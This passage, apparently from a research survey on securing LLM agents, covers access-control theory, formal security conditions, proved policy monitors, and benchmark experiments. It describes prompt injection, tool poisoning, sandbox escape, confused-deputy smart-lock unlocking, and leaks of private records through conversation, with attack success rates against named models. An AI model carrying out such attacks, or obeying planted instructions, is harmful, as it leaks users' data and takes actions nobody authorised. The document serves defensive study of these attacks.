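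Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. Commands test for certain rights, then add or remove rights and create or delete subjects and objects. The question is whether a given right can ever appear in a cell that lacked it.

The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rights in the cells record the symbols on the machine's tape, and creating new subjects makes the tape longer. The commands make the right in question appear only if the machine halts. A program that could always predict whether the right will appear could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

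The result depends on commands that can create new subjects or objects without limit and make several changes at once. If commands can't create subjects or objects, the number of possible tables is finite and an exhaustive search gives the answer, though the search may take a very long time. The question is also decidable when each command makes only one change.

The result therefore does not cover a system with fixed sets of agents, tools and rights. Acharya and Gupta likewise call their privilege property decidable for finite-state systems. A system whose agents create helpers freely and trade rights under general rules may be harder to analyse. The subset rule for delegation avoids this difficulty, because no chain of helpers can obtain a right that the first agent lacked.

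A monitor can check calls as they happen despite undecidability. One of Schneider's automata keeps the whole table of rights as its state and updates it after every change, so it can decide whether to allow each operation without predicting the next.

### Why the text alone is not enough

To guarantee anything about authority, a check needs information the model may not have. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove this with two runs in which the model reads the same user request and the same document text, written by Ava in one run and by an attacker in the other. Ava is allowed to perform the proposed action, but the attacker is not.

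A deterministic check that uses only what the model sees gets the same input in both runs, so it has to give the same answer. Allowing the action lets the attacker succeed, and refusing it blocks Ava's legitimate work.

Randomizing the check would not help, because it would allow the action with the same probability in both runs. Adding the author's name to the context would help only if the attacker could not forge it, and the check would then rely on a record kept outside the model. This is a worst-case argument, so a well-trained model could still refuse nearly every attack.

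If Ava may either archive or delete a report, records of authors and permissions cannot show which one Ava wants. That choice depends on the request itself or the model's interpretation of it. A useful agent therefore needs a rule outside the model that limits what the agent may do, and a model or user to choose among the permitted actions.

The quality of the records affects usefulness as well as security. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of deciding whose permissions to check, using 351 small symbolic cases of delegation and no language model:

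| Whose permissions the rule checks | Secure tasks completed | Unsafe runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| only the person who made the request | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| everyone who might have written the data | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| everyone who did contribute, according to authenticated records | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The last row is the strongest argument for keeping good records of authorship, but that argument depends on the records being correct, as does Conflux's confinement theorem.

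### Exhaustive search in small models

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also built two evaluators that test a defence without relying on how any particular language model behaves. One of them, SLED, takes a finite description of a defence, including its principals, permissions, documents and tools. It treats the language model as an adversary that may propose any well-formed call, and explores every possible run up to a fixed bound.

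Finding no violations up to a bound does not rule them out in longer runs, because two defences can behave identically up to that point and differ at the next step. The bounds also have to stay small. With a depth limit of three, SLED finished only three of 12 generated environments within an hour each. In one of the others, it had counted 258,883,584 runs when time ran out.

SLED also needs the code that nested agents would run. Of 20 constructed tasks, 12 depended on such code. Without it, SLED had to report a possible violation in all 12. With it, SLED cleared seven and found an unsafe branch in the other five. The unsafe branches came from a fault the researchers had deliberately put in the nested defence.

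SLED-V examines a defence's rules directly, in a format that automatic solvers can analyse. It also weakens the rules one at a time to test whether a positive result is meaningful. If the security property still holds after every change, it follows from how the model is written and is not evidence that the defence works. The reference model has one principal, one action and one permission, so a positive result confirms the rule only in that case. Neither evaluator examines the software that an organisation would deploy.

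### Conditions with and without a test

A monitor can enforce a condition only if a program can evaluate it. MCPShield's tool integrity property passes this test. It requires the definition of a tool at every call to be identical to the definition the user approved:

def_now(t) = def_approved(t).

When the user approves a tool, the host hashes the tool's definition, producing a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the text does. Before each call, the host computes the hash again and compares the two. This catches a server that rewrites a tool's description after approval.

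The hash does not cover the code on the server, so a tool that converts currencies can keep its description while new code copies every request to a third party. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge this gap and suggest that closing it would take reproducible builds, formal specifications of what tools do and monitoring of how they behave.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, set out formal conditions for a secure MCP system that mix the two kinds. Two of them are

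Process(p) ⇒ Secure(p) ∧ ValidTools(p), for every prompt p,

Received(m) ⇒ Sent(m), for every message m.

Sent(m) means an authenticated party sent the message and nobody altered it on the way, which a digital signature can establish. Secure(p) means the prompt is not a malicious injection, and ValidTools(p) means the chosen tools suit the user's intent. No known procedure decides Secure(p) or ValidTools(p), so the formula states a goal without a way to check it.

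The researchers built 17 attacks that violate their conditions and ran each one 15 times on three hosts: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI host with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor. One of the attacks applied only to Cursor. Some of the success rates were:

| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Tool shadowing (a malicious tool imitates a legitimate one) | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
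| Sandbox escape | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool poisoning (instructions hidden in a tool's description) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Altering messages in transit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Software can detect altered messages, but nothing in the tested systems did, so altering them worked every time. Prompt injection has no exact test, and the results of those attacks depended on the host and its model. Newer models may refuse more prompt injections, but a better model can't detect that somebody changed a message before it arrived.

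The rates describe attacks under conditions the researchers set up, so they don't show how often such attacks happen or succeed in ordinary use. Fifteen runs also leave a wide margin of error. An attack that works one time in ten would fail all 15 times in about a fifth of such experiments.

Yang and colleagues also tested two added defences against 11 of the attacks. On average, one stopped 17.9 percent and the other 28.9 percent. With one of them on, tool shadowing on the OpenAI host succeeded in 13 of 15 runs, up from 8, though the increase could be due to chance.

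### Security that depends on context

Part of the trouble with a condition like Secure(p) is that the same text can be harmless or malicious. "Delete the file with ID 13" is routine if the user asks for it and an attack if a web page does. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, therefore define security relative to a context, which includes the user's request, the trace so far, the agent's memory, the authenticated sources and a graph of who may access what. An action is secure if it has four properties:

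| Property | What it asks | What a program would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Does the run as a whole serve a permitted request? | the purpose of the request and of the run |
| Action alignment | Does this action serve the request? | the purpose of the action |
| Source authorization | Do the instructions behind the action come from an authenticated source? | which inputs the model followed, and who wrote them |
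| Data isolation | May the data go from each of their sources to each destination? | where the data came from, and the access graph |

Data isolation is close to the data-flow constraint in Alex's case. Source authorization resembles the privilege constraint, but its formula only checks whether a source is authenticated, so an authenticated colleague with no permission for the action would pass. The two alignment properties cover more than permissions, labels and budgets. They would catch a cooking assistant that buys a new pan when the user only asked for ingredients, even if it had permission to shop and money to spend. The framework does not cover resource exhaustion.

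Siu and colleagues use the term "oracle functions" for whatever would answer the questions in the table. They use these functions to specify the information a defence needs, without claiming that a program can supply it perfectly. Finding out which inputs a model followed is an open problem in interpretability research. Another language model can judge an action's purpose, but an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

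Their combined formula has a logical flaw. Let A stand for "the action serves the request" and S for "every source behind the action is authenticated". The formula requires A, and separately requires S or A. But

A ∧ (S ∨ A) = A,

so the condition on sources never excludes anything.

In one of their examples, a recipe website tells a shopping agent to pay with the method ending in 9876. They class this as a violation because only the user should choose how to pay, but they also say that the purchase serves the request, so the formula accepts it. The exception is sensible, since a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe wants it to obey instructions like "bake at 350°F". Separate permissions for each kind of choice would let a website set the oven temperature but not choose the payment method.

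The four properties can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might copy a sensitive file into a repository and later make the whole repository readable by everyone, even though each step serves its task. Siu and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete.

### A policy core proved in Lean

*Agenra* concentrates on conditions that a program can compute. It implements the core of its monitor in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Many of the proofs are about the same functions that decide live calls, so those proofs apply to the code that runs, not just to a model of it.

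Their main example is an agent that has to send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. Before the agent starts, the application installs three rules:

- The body of the email must come from `Sanitize`, a function that selects the approved fields.
- The recipient must be the address that a particular directory lookup returned.
- The agent may attempt to send only once.

Each call must be allowed by both a list of the user's permissions and a separate list that limits the application. The monitor counts the call against both lists before the tool runs, so if only one send is allowed, a failed send uses it up.

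If the agent follows an injected instruction to send the raw report, the report's confidential label blocks the send. If another document gives a new address for Alice, the monitor ignores that address, because only the directory lookup can supply it. If two lookups return different addresses, the monitor refuses to use either for the rest of the task. The application can also require a person to approve the exact call. If the agent then produces an identical summary, the new copy needs a new approval.

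A separate theorem covers each of these rules. The first shows that the body of every permitted email has the declared origin, and the second that no use of a permission exceeds its quota. The third shows that data from a confidential source can reach a public destination only through a trusted release function such as `Sanitize`, provided that the system tracks every dependency and labels every source correctly. This third theorem does not establish noninterference, because it does not cover timing or hidden reads.

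### When a wider permission breaks a task

Operators change permissions often, and when permissions run out with use, widening one can make the monitor block a call it used to allow. Suppose an agent may delete objects A and B once each. For each call, the monitor uses the first permission in its list that fits and has not run out. The list is "delete B, once" followed by "delete A, once", and an operator widens the first entry to "delete A or B, once". If the agent now deletes A first, that uses up the widened entry, and the monitor blocks the deletion of B, which the old list would have allowed.

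| Calls | Old list | Wider list |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | allowed | refuses B |
| B, then A | allowed | allowed |
| A, then A | refuses the second A | allowed |

Under the wider list, deleting A uses up the first entry, leaving no entry for B. The change breaks a legitimate workflow and permits a forbidden one. Testing individual calls would miss both problems, and so would a single test run that happened to delete B first.

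A better rule for choosing entries cannot always prevent this. An agent might have one permission to delete "A or B" and another to delete "A or C", each good for one use. When the agent deletes A, the monitor must use up one of them. The agent can then no longer delete B if the monitor uses up "A or B", or C if it uses up "A or C", so the right choice depends on a call the agent has not made yet. Adam Barth and John Mitchell had found the same problem in digital media licences.

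*Agenra* therefore checks separately whether every workflow that succeeded before a policy change still does, and whether any forbidden workflow now succeeds. For the first check, it proves that every old workflow still succeeds, whatever its length, if each successful charge under the old list has a matching successful charge under the new one, and the two sets of counters afterwards are again related in a way that lets the matching continue.

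Raising a quota or adding a permission at the end of the list always meets the condition. Swapping two neighbouring permissions meets it if no call could use both. For other changes, a Python program generates a candidate relation between the old and new counters, and Lean checks it.

The researchers tested this on 51 changes that they wrote themselves, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separately written program explored every possible sequence of calls and found that 21 changes preserved all workflows and 30 did not. The checker certified exactly those 21. Because the changes were invented, this test does not show how many real changes the checker could certify.

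They also certified one real change in Dyad, an open-source app builder, which raised its agent's free quota from five messages to ten. This only partly matched the real software, because Dyad refunds failed messages and resets the quota after a time.

A change that preserves every old workflow can still be unsafe. For example, raising the send quota in the report task from one to two keeps the old workflows but also allows a second email. *Agenra* looks for forbidden sequences with a bounded search that calls the same Lean functions as the live monitor. For the report task, searching up to six events took 0.8 seconds, while searching up to eight took 154 seconds and more than 12 million steps.

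### What the proofs leave to trust

The proofs cover only the Lean core. Python code translates the policy, passes each call to the core and runs the tools, and nobody has proved that code correct. Operators also have to trust the Lean compiler, the content scanners and the declarations of what each tool does. They have to trust that `Sanitize` removes every secret and that the directory returns Alice's real address. The theorem on preserving workflows assumes that calls run one at a time, so it does not apply to an agent that makes several at once.

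In live trials of an earlier version of the report policy, attacks made an unguarded Qwen model send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and an unguarded Hermes model in 1 of 20. *Agenra* reduced both to zero, and so did a simple hand-written guard. Under attack, Qwen completed only 5 of its 20 tasks and Hermes only 10, with or without a guard. In separate trials on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded against three configurations of Claude even without a guard, so those trials show no benefit from a guard.

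That earlier policy required the email's body to be public but did not require it to come from `Sanitize`. When the researchers replayed calls recorded during the trials, the policy allowed five whose bodies had the wrong origin. They then added the rule about `Sanitize`, which rejects all five. An agent could still run `Sanitize` on an attacker's text and send the result to Alice, until the researchers also restricted the function's input.

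A wrong declaration can have a similar effect. In one test, the researchers registered a tool that deletes several objects at once, with a declaration that omitted some of its effects. The monitor allowed a deletion that the declaration did not mention, which was the correct decision for the tool as declared.

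## Experiments on privilege and data-flow enforcement

A proof about a monitor's rules does not establish that the surrounding software supplies the labels and permissions the proof assumes, or that an agent can still do its work under the rules. Researchers study both questions by running defended agents on tasks in which an attacker has planted text. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging application Slack.

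### Attack success and utility

AgentDojo's user tasks are things a person might ask for, such as paying a bill. Its injection tasks are things an attacker might want, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. Costa and colleagues used 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. To stage an attack, researchers put instructions for an injection task into data the agent will read during a user task, such as the body of an email. When the run ends, fixed functions check the simulated accounts and the record of calls to determine whether each of the two tasks was completed.

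The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. An agent that pays a bill for the user and also sends money to the attacker counts towards both. An agent that refuses every request scores zero on both, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other.

### Hiding untrusted text from the model

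Under the label rules, one stranger's email makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built, avoids much of this by not showing the email to the model. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the latest three emails to a colleague on Slack:

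1. The model calls `read_emails(number=3)` and receives the name `#read_emails_0`.
2. It calls `send_message` with the colleague as recipient and `#read_emails_0` as the message.
3. FIDES checks the policy, then inserts the emails' text and sends the message.

No email influenced the choice of tool or recipient, so the call counts as trusted even though the message is untrusted. If the user wants a summary, a second model without tools reads the emails and stores its summary in another variable.

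Some tasks, such as adding a calendar event whenever somebody asks for a meeting, need more than this because the next step depends on what the emails contain. For these tasks, FIDES lets the main model send the second model a yes-or-no question and read the answer. The answer's label records its type as well as its source, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer but reject an untrusted paragraph. As with the fixed-form answers from APPA's branches, a stranger can still change the answer and cause an unwanted event.

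Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. The attacks used planted text that named the agent's own tools. With GPT-4o, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent. FIDES without policy checks allowed 21, because the model could open a variable and continue as usual. With the checks on, no attack broke the policy.

The cost was considerable. The table gives the percentage of user tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked.

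| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables recovered some of the task completions lost to the policy checks, except in the travel tasks. Many travel tasks need only tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leave, so the checks did not reduce the ordinary agent's completions there, while GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Some of the remaining failures are intended under the policy, since many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is hard to distinguish from obeying an injection.

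Two choices in the experiment limit what it shows. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could appear, which nobody could do for a real mailbox. The tested version also did not enforce the yes-or-no format, and most AgentDojo tasks do not need that format, so the results give little evidence about how safe or useful that channel is.

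CaMeL goes further than FIDES by fixing the order of calls before the agent reads any outside content. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone, and a second model without tools processes the text those calls return, so instructions planted in that text can't add a step to the plan.

Injected text can still change what a step acts on, as Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. In their smart-home test, the owner asked a CaMeL agent to give front-door access to a daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. The agent correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but an attacker had added a different ID to the message, so the agent gave the attacker access. A rule that the ID must come from a trusted source would have stopped the attack. It would also have stopped the honest request unless the system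 trusted the daughter's messages, because that ID also came from a message.

### Splitting one agent's privileges

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, present PFI, a system that splits an agent into two parts with separate credentials. One part has the user's full permissions but sees untrusted data only as placeholders. The other reads the raw data and has a weaker access token, which might allow a web search or access to a public folder but not to the user's email. An attacker who takes over this second part therefore gains little privilege.

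PFI also warns the user before untrusted data enter a privileged call, and before the privileged part follows instructions found in such data. The warnings cover an attack that contains no hidden command. For example, a user might ask an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent might find a fake guide that installs malware. Kim and colleagues call this data injection and added such attacks to AgentDojo.

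The researchers tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without a defence, attackers succeeded in 39 to 81 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model. With PFI, they succeeded in none. The researchers also measured the share of tasks that were both completed and free of a successful attack. PFI raised this share from 27.84 to 55.67 percent, averaged over the models. The combined measure is useful because a completion rate alone doesn't account for successful attacks. The undefended GPT-4o agent completed 81 percent of its tasks, but only 12 percent of all tasks were both complete and free of a successful attack.

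PFI's result of zero successes depends on how Kim and colleagues scored the attacks. They count an attack as failed whenever PFI warns the user, because the user may then decline. A user who approves everything would let some of those attacks through.

The researchers examined 108 tasks that the undefended agents completed and PFI did not. In about three-quarters of them, the model had misused a placeholder or sent the reading part a badly formed question, mistakes that had little to do with the policy. A more capable model should make fewer of them, just as o1 made fewer mistakes with FIDES's variables.

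### Rules about whole paths

Giving each agent fewer permissions does not help when one agent can ask another to act for it. In a system that Ji and colleagues attacked, a third-party web-search agent had no access to the front-door lock, but it had hidden instructions to broadcast a request to unlock the door before each search. The smart-lock agent had permission to unlock the door and complied. The lock agent was a confused deputy, and a check of its own permissions would have passed.

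Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, records a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what kind of action it performs, how sensitive that action is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. Rules forbid certain paths through the graph. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write that follows a read of unverified outside content. Another blocks an unverified agent from reaching a sensitive tool, even through other agents. Ji and colleagues contrast SEAgent with earlier policy systems, including Progent, which often judge individual interactions between an agent and a tool.

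On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.14 percent to zero. The researchers measured its effect on ordinary tasks with a different benchmark, API-Bank, which scores whether an agent makes the right calls. With SEAgent's memory component on, overall correctness fell from 72.97 to 68.29 percent. For tasks with two tools it fell from 74.39 to 50.00 percent, while tasks with one tool or with three or more showed small gains. These results don't show what share of AgentDojo tasks SEAgent completed. That share could be low, because SEAgent's rule about outside content resembles a check under which an ordinary GPT-4o agent completed only 20 percent of its Slack tasks.

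SEAgent's decisions also depend heavily on how data sources are labelled. In one false alarm, it blocked an agent from recording health data after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled as unverified content. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the alarm. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this change would also let a stranger's text influence a health record. When no rule matches a path, SEAgent allows the call, so it protects only against dangerous paths that its designers foresaw.

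### When the model ignores the attack

In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) ran 24 AgentDojo tasks with much newer models. Planted text reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 attacked sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's goal, even without a monitor. Without a monitor, DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved four attacker goals: a payment to the attacker, a secret posted on a web page, a colleague's removal from the workspace and a phishing link sent to another colleague. Two monitors between them stopped all ten of the attacker's calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted while they were on.

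In a follow-up experiment with Gemini 3.6 Flash and two other models, an attacker who failed at first could rewrite the text and try again. None of the models attempted the attacker's goal in any of the 209 trials that gave a clear result.

An attack success rate therefore depends on both whether the model attempts the harmful call and whether the software stops it. If the model never attempts the call, the test doesn't show whether the software would have stopped it. The test can still measure how much the software reduces task completion. On tasks without planted text, agents in the follow-up completed 68 of 69 sessions without a monitor, and 60 of 68 and 59 of 67 with the two monitors. Those monitors allowed only the changes in AgentDojo's reference solution, so they also refused calls that used, for example, a different date or title.

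*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the software that defends web-browsing agents by supplying the harmful calls directly. Whenever a planted instruction reaches the main model, the test program replaces the model's chosen calls with the attacker's. A defence that passes has therefore not relied on the model to resist the instruction. This setup is close to the assumption Dongol makes for proofs.

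### Labels for web pages

Information-flow control is hard to apply in a browser because one page can contain a shop's text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card number, and the same click tool may open a link or delete an account. In SPIDES, an agent from some of the researchers who built FIDES, website operators label the parts of their pages and the user lists which sites to trust. Everything on other sites counts as untrusted and public. As in FIDES, the model receives variable names in place of text that would make the context's label more restrictive.

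SPIDES applies the rules according to what an action could do:

- It always allows the agent to look at a page.
- It allows a click or a form submission on a trusted site only if nothing untrusted has influenced it, because the user may have an account there.
- It allows typing into a form if the context is trusted or if the site may read the data.
- It never lets the agent run code in the page, because it can't tell in advance what the code would do.

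When an action breaks a rule, SPIDES asks the user.

Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and ran the test five times with each of five models. SPIDES stopped every attack. SOPGuard, which asks for approval when data move from one site to another, let through 53.2 to 73.2 percent of attacks, since an attacker can do a lot of harm within one site. A third defence, UCM, hides text written by a site's users from the model but shows it short answers extracted from that text. UCM stopped every planted instruction, but between 43 and 63 percent of the data injections worked.

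The table weights the study's separate results by the number of tasks or attacks of each kind. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7 | 91.1 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0 | 88.2 | 77.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 67.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
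| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5 | 88.9 | 82.2 |

In 50 of the 56 attacks, the test program could make the harmful calls in the model's place, so the attack figures do not measure how easily these models are misled. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES than without it, partly because SPIDES hid some of the passwords and phishing messages that led Anthropic's safety filters to stop some of its replies. The other gaps in task completion, of 5 to 11 points, are much smaller than GPT-4o's with FIDES, but the benchmarks differ, so newer models may explain only part of the improvement. The completion figures also assume that the user approves every request in these harmless runs, which averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task.

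SPIDES needs labels that websites do not publish today. These labels identify sites, not people, so SPIDES may miss a leak from one part of a site to another, such as the one in the attack on Alex's repository.

### Real servers and prescribed calls

Liu's main benchmark scripts every call instead of using a language model. It covers eight rules for software that connects agents to MCP tools. For example, a tool's description can't grant authority, a user's approval can't replace a missing permission, and the monitor must check the file a call will actually open, whatever name the caller gave.

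Two independently written monitors each blocked all 18 scripted violations and let all 25 legitimate jobs finish. A setup with conventional controls, including an ownership check, a scan of tool descriptions and a user who approves every request, let 11 of the 18 violations through. The monitors' perfect scores were to be expected because the violations test the same eight rules that the monitors implement.

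Liu learned more by removing the monitor's checks one at a time. Without the check for a matching permission, six more attacks succeeded. Without the check on which file a call actually opens, the monitor still blocked all 18 violations, and only a separate test exposed an unauthorised read. Testing with the 18 cases alone would therefore have missed this serious flaw.

Liu then ran scripted jobs on real MCP servers to see where a secret could go once an agent had permission to read it. The table compares three approaches. The first checks each call's permissions. The second restricts the whole session after a sensitive read, using a policy matched to ChainCaps. The third gives the agent a handle, which is a reference that lets software move the secret without showing it to the agent.

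| Scripted job | Permissions per call | Session restriction | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a secret to a permitted website | leaks | blocks | blocks |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | completes | refuses | completes |
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | completes | refuses | completes |
| Send a secret the agent already knows | leaks | blocks | leaks |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | leaks | leaks | leaks |

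Per-call permissions fail in the same way as MCPShield's inequality, because the check never connects the read with the write. Handles give the best balance, as long as the agent has no other copy of the secret. Every approach fails if a label is wrong. Speed is not a problem, because the slower of Liu's two monitors added only about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy.

### Leaks without planted instructions

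An attacker can also simply talk to the agent. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies personal assistants that hold private records and deal with outsiders. One existing defence is to instruct the assistant, in its prompt, to verify the identity of anyone who requests information, ask the person concerned for consent, and wait for the answer. This works only if the model recognises requests for information.

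In one of the researchers' attacks, the outsider creates a shared page with a blank section for the assistant's notes on a man's health. The assistant treats this as joint work and fills in the diagnosis. In another, the outsider lists true and false records together and asks the assistant to clean up the page. The assistant refuses to delete the true records, which shows the outsider which ones are true. This second leak is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described, since the assistant writes nothing private.

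Three such attacks extracted 43.8 to 75.6 percent of the private items, whereas the attacks the procedure was designed to resist extracted at most 3 percent. Shim and colleagues then moved the check out of the conversation and into a system called FlowSeal, which labels records by owner and inspects every call that writes or shares data. FlowSeal kept leaks between 0 and 3.3 percent across eight attacks. It completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best of the five prompt-based defences.

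FlowSeal still uses a language model to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record. The model is harder to mislead because it does not see the outsider's conversation, but its judgement is not a guarantee. FlowSeal's threat model also excludes prompt injection, so its results can't replace a test like the one in AgentDojo.

### How labels spread between agents

Hidden variables and handles limit label creep inside one agent. Another approach is to divide the work among several agents, so that a sensitive document tightens the label of only one context. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, November 2026) uses simulation to examine how far this division can limit label creep.

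The main experiments used 1,000 random task graphs, each with 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The researchers divided the calls among five agents and connected the agents in ten ways: all to all, in a ring, through a central coordinator, in a hierarchy, in five random networks, and in a network made to fit each task. Certain calls introduced a "high-sensitivity" label. Any agent that received labelled information kept the label for the rest of the run, even if it only passed the information on.

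Because of this last rule, the connections between agents affect how far a high label spreads. If two agents have to communicate through a coordinator, one sensitive result gives the coordinator a high label, and its later messages spread that label to agents that didn't need the result. If the two agents are linked directly, only the receiver gets the high label.

Gregory and colleagues measured lost utility as the share of calls that introduce a high label or run under one. They compared it with network density, the fraction of possible direct links that exist. The rank correlation across nine networks was −0.96, so denser networks almost always lost less utility. The calculation leaves out the network fitted to each task because it has no fixed shape. The exact coefficient matters less than the mechanism because the simulation's rules come close to implying a strong relation. Five of the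 nine networks are random graphs, and messages always take the shortest route.

The avoidable part of the loss was also modest. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the coordinator design lost about 5 percentage points more than the network fitted to the task, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3. Using more agents lowered the loss, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents. But adding agents also adds links to monitor, from 10 with 5 agents to 190 with 20 in a fully connected network.

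Even the fitted network lost utility, because some calls really depend on sensitive results. Better design can't recover that utility without an authorised way to loosen labels.

Simulating agents without a language model can isolate the effect of the label rule and the network. It also let Gregory and colleagues run ten million executions for each design, which would be impractical with real agents. The simulation cannot show how many tasks would fail, because a call under a high label may go to a private destination and break no rule, and a real agent might reorder its work or find another way after a refusal. The "lost utility" therefore measures how far labels spread, and the number of unfinished tasks could be much lower than it suggests.

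### What counts as a successful attack

Some results depend on how the researchers scored a run. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) re-examined their earlier experiment on poisoned tool descriptions, which used four small open models. The agents could read an internal note and write to an outbox. In some runs, the tool descriptions or the summary of available tools contained an instruction to forward everything the agent read. In the original results, attacks appeared to succeed only with poisoned text.

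The grading program had produced much of that pattern. It received a flag for whether the run used a poisoned version, and it could record a successful attack only if the flag was on. If an agent used two tools exactly as the user had asked, the program could grade the run as harmless if the text was clean and as a successful attack if it was poisoned. When the researchers graded the same behaviour without the flag, 58 of 70 recorded attacks or attempted hijacks were authorised, completed tasks. Three leaks of protected data were real, and in each the agent wrote the internal note to the outbox without permission. In a fourth case, the agent sent an unauthorised message that contained only a weather report.

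The size of the experiment was also misleading, because its 10,200 runs were repetitions of 180 distinct requests, and the models gave the same output each time a request was repeated. For 84 of the 180 requests, the output did not meet the requirements for a valid call, so it provided no evidence about security. One model failed this way on all 45 of its requests. If these failures had been counted as resisted attacks, that model would have appeared to be one of the safest, although it was the least functional.

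Ahmed and Abbas propose a test that changes only the label saying whether a run was an attack, keeps the recorded behaviour fixed, and checks that the grade stays the same. Their audit covers one experiment and does not show that others share the fault. AgentDojo's functions avoid this error by inspecting what happened in the simulated accounts, but they can still miscount.

AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected these and other doubtful cases by hand. In some, AgentDojo had counted a success although the monitor had blocked the call. In others, the policy allowed what the attacker wanted, such as a Slack message with no link and no private data. In a third group, the attacker had changed the wording of a text without changing which tools the agent used. Only the blocked calls are plain counting errors. A user who receives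 a summary rewritten by an attacker may well consider the attack successful. FIDES's result of zero successful attacks therefore means that no attack broke its policy, which permits some unwelcome results.

### Zero successes compared with a proof

A real attacker can choose an attack that is not on a benchmark's list. A confinement theorem such as Conflux's covers every sequence of calls, as long as its assumptions hold. Liu's 18 violations did not reveal a missing check because that check happened not to be needed to catch any of them, but a proof attempt would have had to use it at some step.

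The zero result is also weak statistical evidence. No model attempted the attacker's goal in 209 trials, for which Liu gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent on the true rate, at 95 percent confidence. If the rate were that high and the outcomes were independent, an attacker who filed a hundred issues would have about an 84 percent chance of at least one success. The limit applies only to attacks like those tested.

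The zero result for SPIDES is stronger evidence about its software, because most of the attacks test whether the program blocks what its rules forbid, regardless of how persuasive the planted text is. The experiment doesn't test whether websites would supply correct labels, because the researchers wrote the labels themselves.

Experiments can establish things that proofs leave out. For example, theorems about labels cannot be used to predict that GPT-4o will confuse its variables, or that hiding passwords will help Claude Opus 5.5 finish more tasks. Experiments can also find places where a program departs from its design. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, gives each tool a separate component and flags any component that uses a tool outside the plan. Ji and colleagues found that it created extra, unnamed components for intermediate steps and did not properly check their permissions. When planted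 text reached one of these components, the agent opened the front door. A correct proof about the isolation rule could have missed this flaw, because it would have assumed that the rule applied to every component.

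## Experiments on resource exhaustion

AgentDojo's checking functions can detect a payment to an attacker because the money leaves a simulated account. In an attack on resources, however, the agent may still complete the task and give the user the right answer, so the only harm is the extra consumption. Researchers therefore compare consumption with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the reported increase tenfold.

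### Long chains behind correct answers

Model providers let developers cap the length of a single response. If the cap is M tokens and an agent makes n model calls, its total output can still reach nM tokens. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, six calls can produce 98,304 tokens.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this gap with a malicious MCP server. The server offered the same function as the unmodified version and eventually returned the same result, but its messages first led the agent through a series of long calls. The study ran six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, on 464 single-tool queries in a simulated agent, with the unmodified server as the baseline.

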